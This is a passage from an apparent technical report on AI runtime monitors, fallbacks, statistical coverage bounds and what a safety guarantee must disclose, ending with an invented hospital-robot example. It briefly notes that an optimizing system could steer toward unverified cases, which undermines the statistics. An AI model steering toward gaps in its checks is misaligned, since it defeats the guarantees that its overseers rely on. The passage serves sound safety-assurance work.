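The miss rate is the share of departures that the monitor detects too late or not at all. If 1% of cases leave the set, the monitor misses 1% of those, and the fallback fails in 0.1% of them, the bound falls from about 1% to 0.011%. If fog both causes the departures and blinds the monitor, the miss rate can approach 100%, which returns the bound to about 1%.

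*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested monitors on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each system had two monitors, one for each assumption in its proof. Multiplying their outputs gave an estimate of the chance that both assumptions held. In its worst range, this estimate overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. The single monitors' worst errors were between 32 and 46 points. Combining the monitors therefore reduced the worst error, but 18 points is still far too large to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million.

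Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as independent but warn about violations that share a cause. The warning matters most when a proof relies on redundant sensors, which can fail together, as the three AI monitors can.

A data-based uncertainty set can trigger the fallback earlier. *When World Models Lie* (2026) draws a region around each prediction and adjusts the region's size based on recent errors. The guarantee limits the share of time steps at which the real outcome falls outside the region, provided the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. A 5% limit would still allow 50 such steps in a run of 1,000, and any one of them might cause a crash.

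The monitor must also act in time. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second, has 0.5 metres of free space and needs 0.3 metres to stop, it must detect the danger within 0.2 seconds. *CIPS* (2026) calculates the longest safe delay between checks, whereas monitoring methods usually assume ideal timing. The fallback needs its own proof at the design stage, as *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains, and that proof should cover every state in which the monitor may trigger the fallback.

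Frequent checks also eventually produce a false alarm by chance. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) keeps the probability of a false alarm during an episode below a chosen limit, however often it checks. That keeps the system useful, but the monitor may still miss real departures. To measure how often it does, engineers need examples of such departures, which may be rare.

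Guarantees about response time can weaken when the accepted risk is small. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, gives separate time limits for detecting a problem and containing it. Halving the accepted probability of failure in either phase doubles that phase's time limit. A developer who asks for very high confidence may therefore get a limit too long to prevent harm.

### Narrow domains with measured error

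Engineers can build a world model by hand where they know or control the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as an example. In a warehouse, engineers can exclude pedestrians, fix the lighting and limit every vehicle's speed. They can then measure the model's errors under the conditions of use. They must also keep the system within those conditions and repeat the measurements when something changes.

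He and colleagues propose using a proof for the cases a verifier can handle and statistical tests for the rest. Suppose a proof shows that no harm can occur in 99% of cases. If 299 tests drawn from the remaining 1% produce no failure, the failure rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence. The overall risk is then at most one in 10,000. Without the proof, supporting the same claim would take about 30,000 tests.

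The saving depends on drawing the 299 cases in the same proportions as they occur in use. If an optimizing system steers toward the unproven cases, they may make up much more than 1% of use, and a much larger share of them may be harmful. The method therefore works best when the AI system cannot influence which cases occur, or when a worst-case proof covers everything the system can influence.

### What a tuned guarantee must disclose

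Small modelling choices can change a published budget. In Al-Eryani's network, a modelling error of a fraction of a percent changed the safety margin by only 1%, but changed the calculated number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate by a factor of three. Al-Eryani concludes that anyone who publishes such a budget must also state the smallest margin that counts as sufficient. *CENTRY* likewise recommends keeping the conditions of each guarantee visible when several are combined.

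The table gives a complete claim for ten delivery robots in one wing of a hospital. The figures are invented.

| Item to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | A robot hits a person, per trip |
| Uncertainty set | People move at up to 2 metres per second, distance readings are correct to within 0.1 metres, and braking starts within 0.3 seconds |
| Risk inside the set | At most 10⁻⁵, because brakes fail once in a million stops and a trip has at most ten stops |
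| Coverage | At least 99.99%, with 95% confidence, from 30,000 trips without a departure |
| Total risk | At most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per trip |
| Tuning | Engineers compared four distance limits on earlier trips and chose 0.1 metres before the 30,000 test trips |
| Independence and shared causes | The coverage figure treats trips as independent, but all ten robots run the same software |
| Choices open to the AI | It plans routes, but hardware limits its speed to 1 metre per second, and its training did not include the safety check |
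| Monitor and fallback | The total includes no reduction for them, because nobody has measured the miss rate |
| Exclusions | Tampering and deliberate attempts to cause a collision |
| Expiry | After a software update, a change to the building or the first recorded departure |
| Price of robustness | Trips take 15% longer than under the nominal plan |

At 100 trips a day, this bound allows about four collisions a year. The actual number may be much lower, since the robots never left the set in 30,000 trips. Over 90% of the bound comes from the limited evidence for coverage, so better brakes would hardly lower it. The hospital could lower the bound by testing longer, or by measuring how often the monitor misses a departure and how often the fallback fails.
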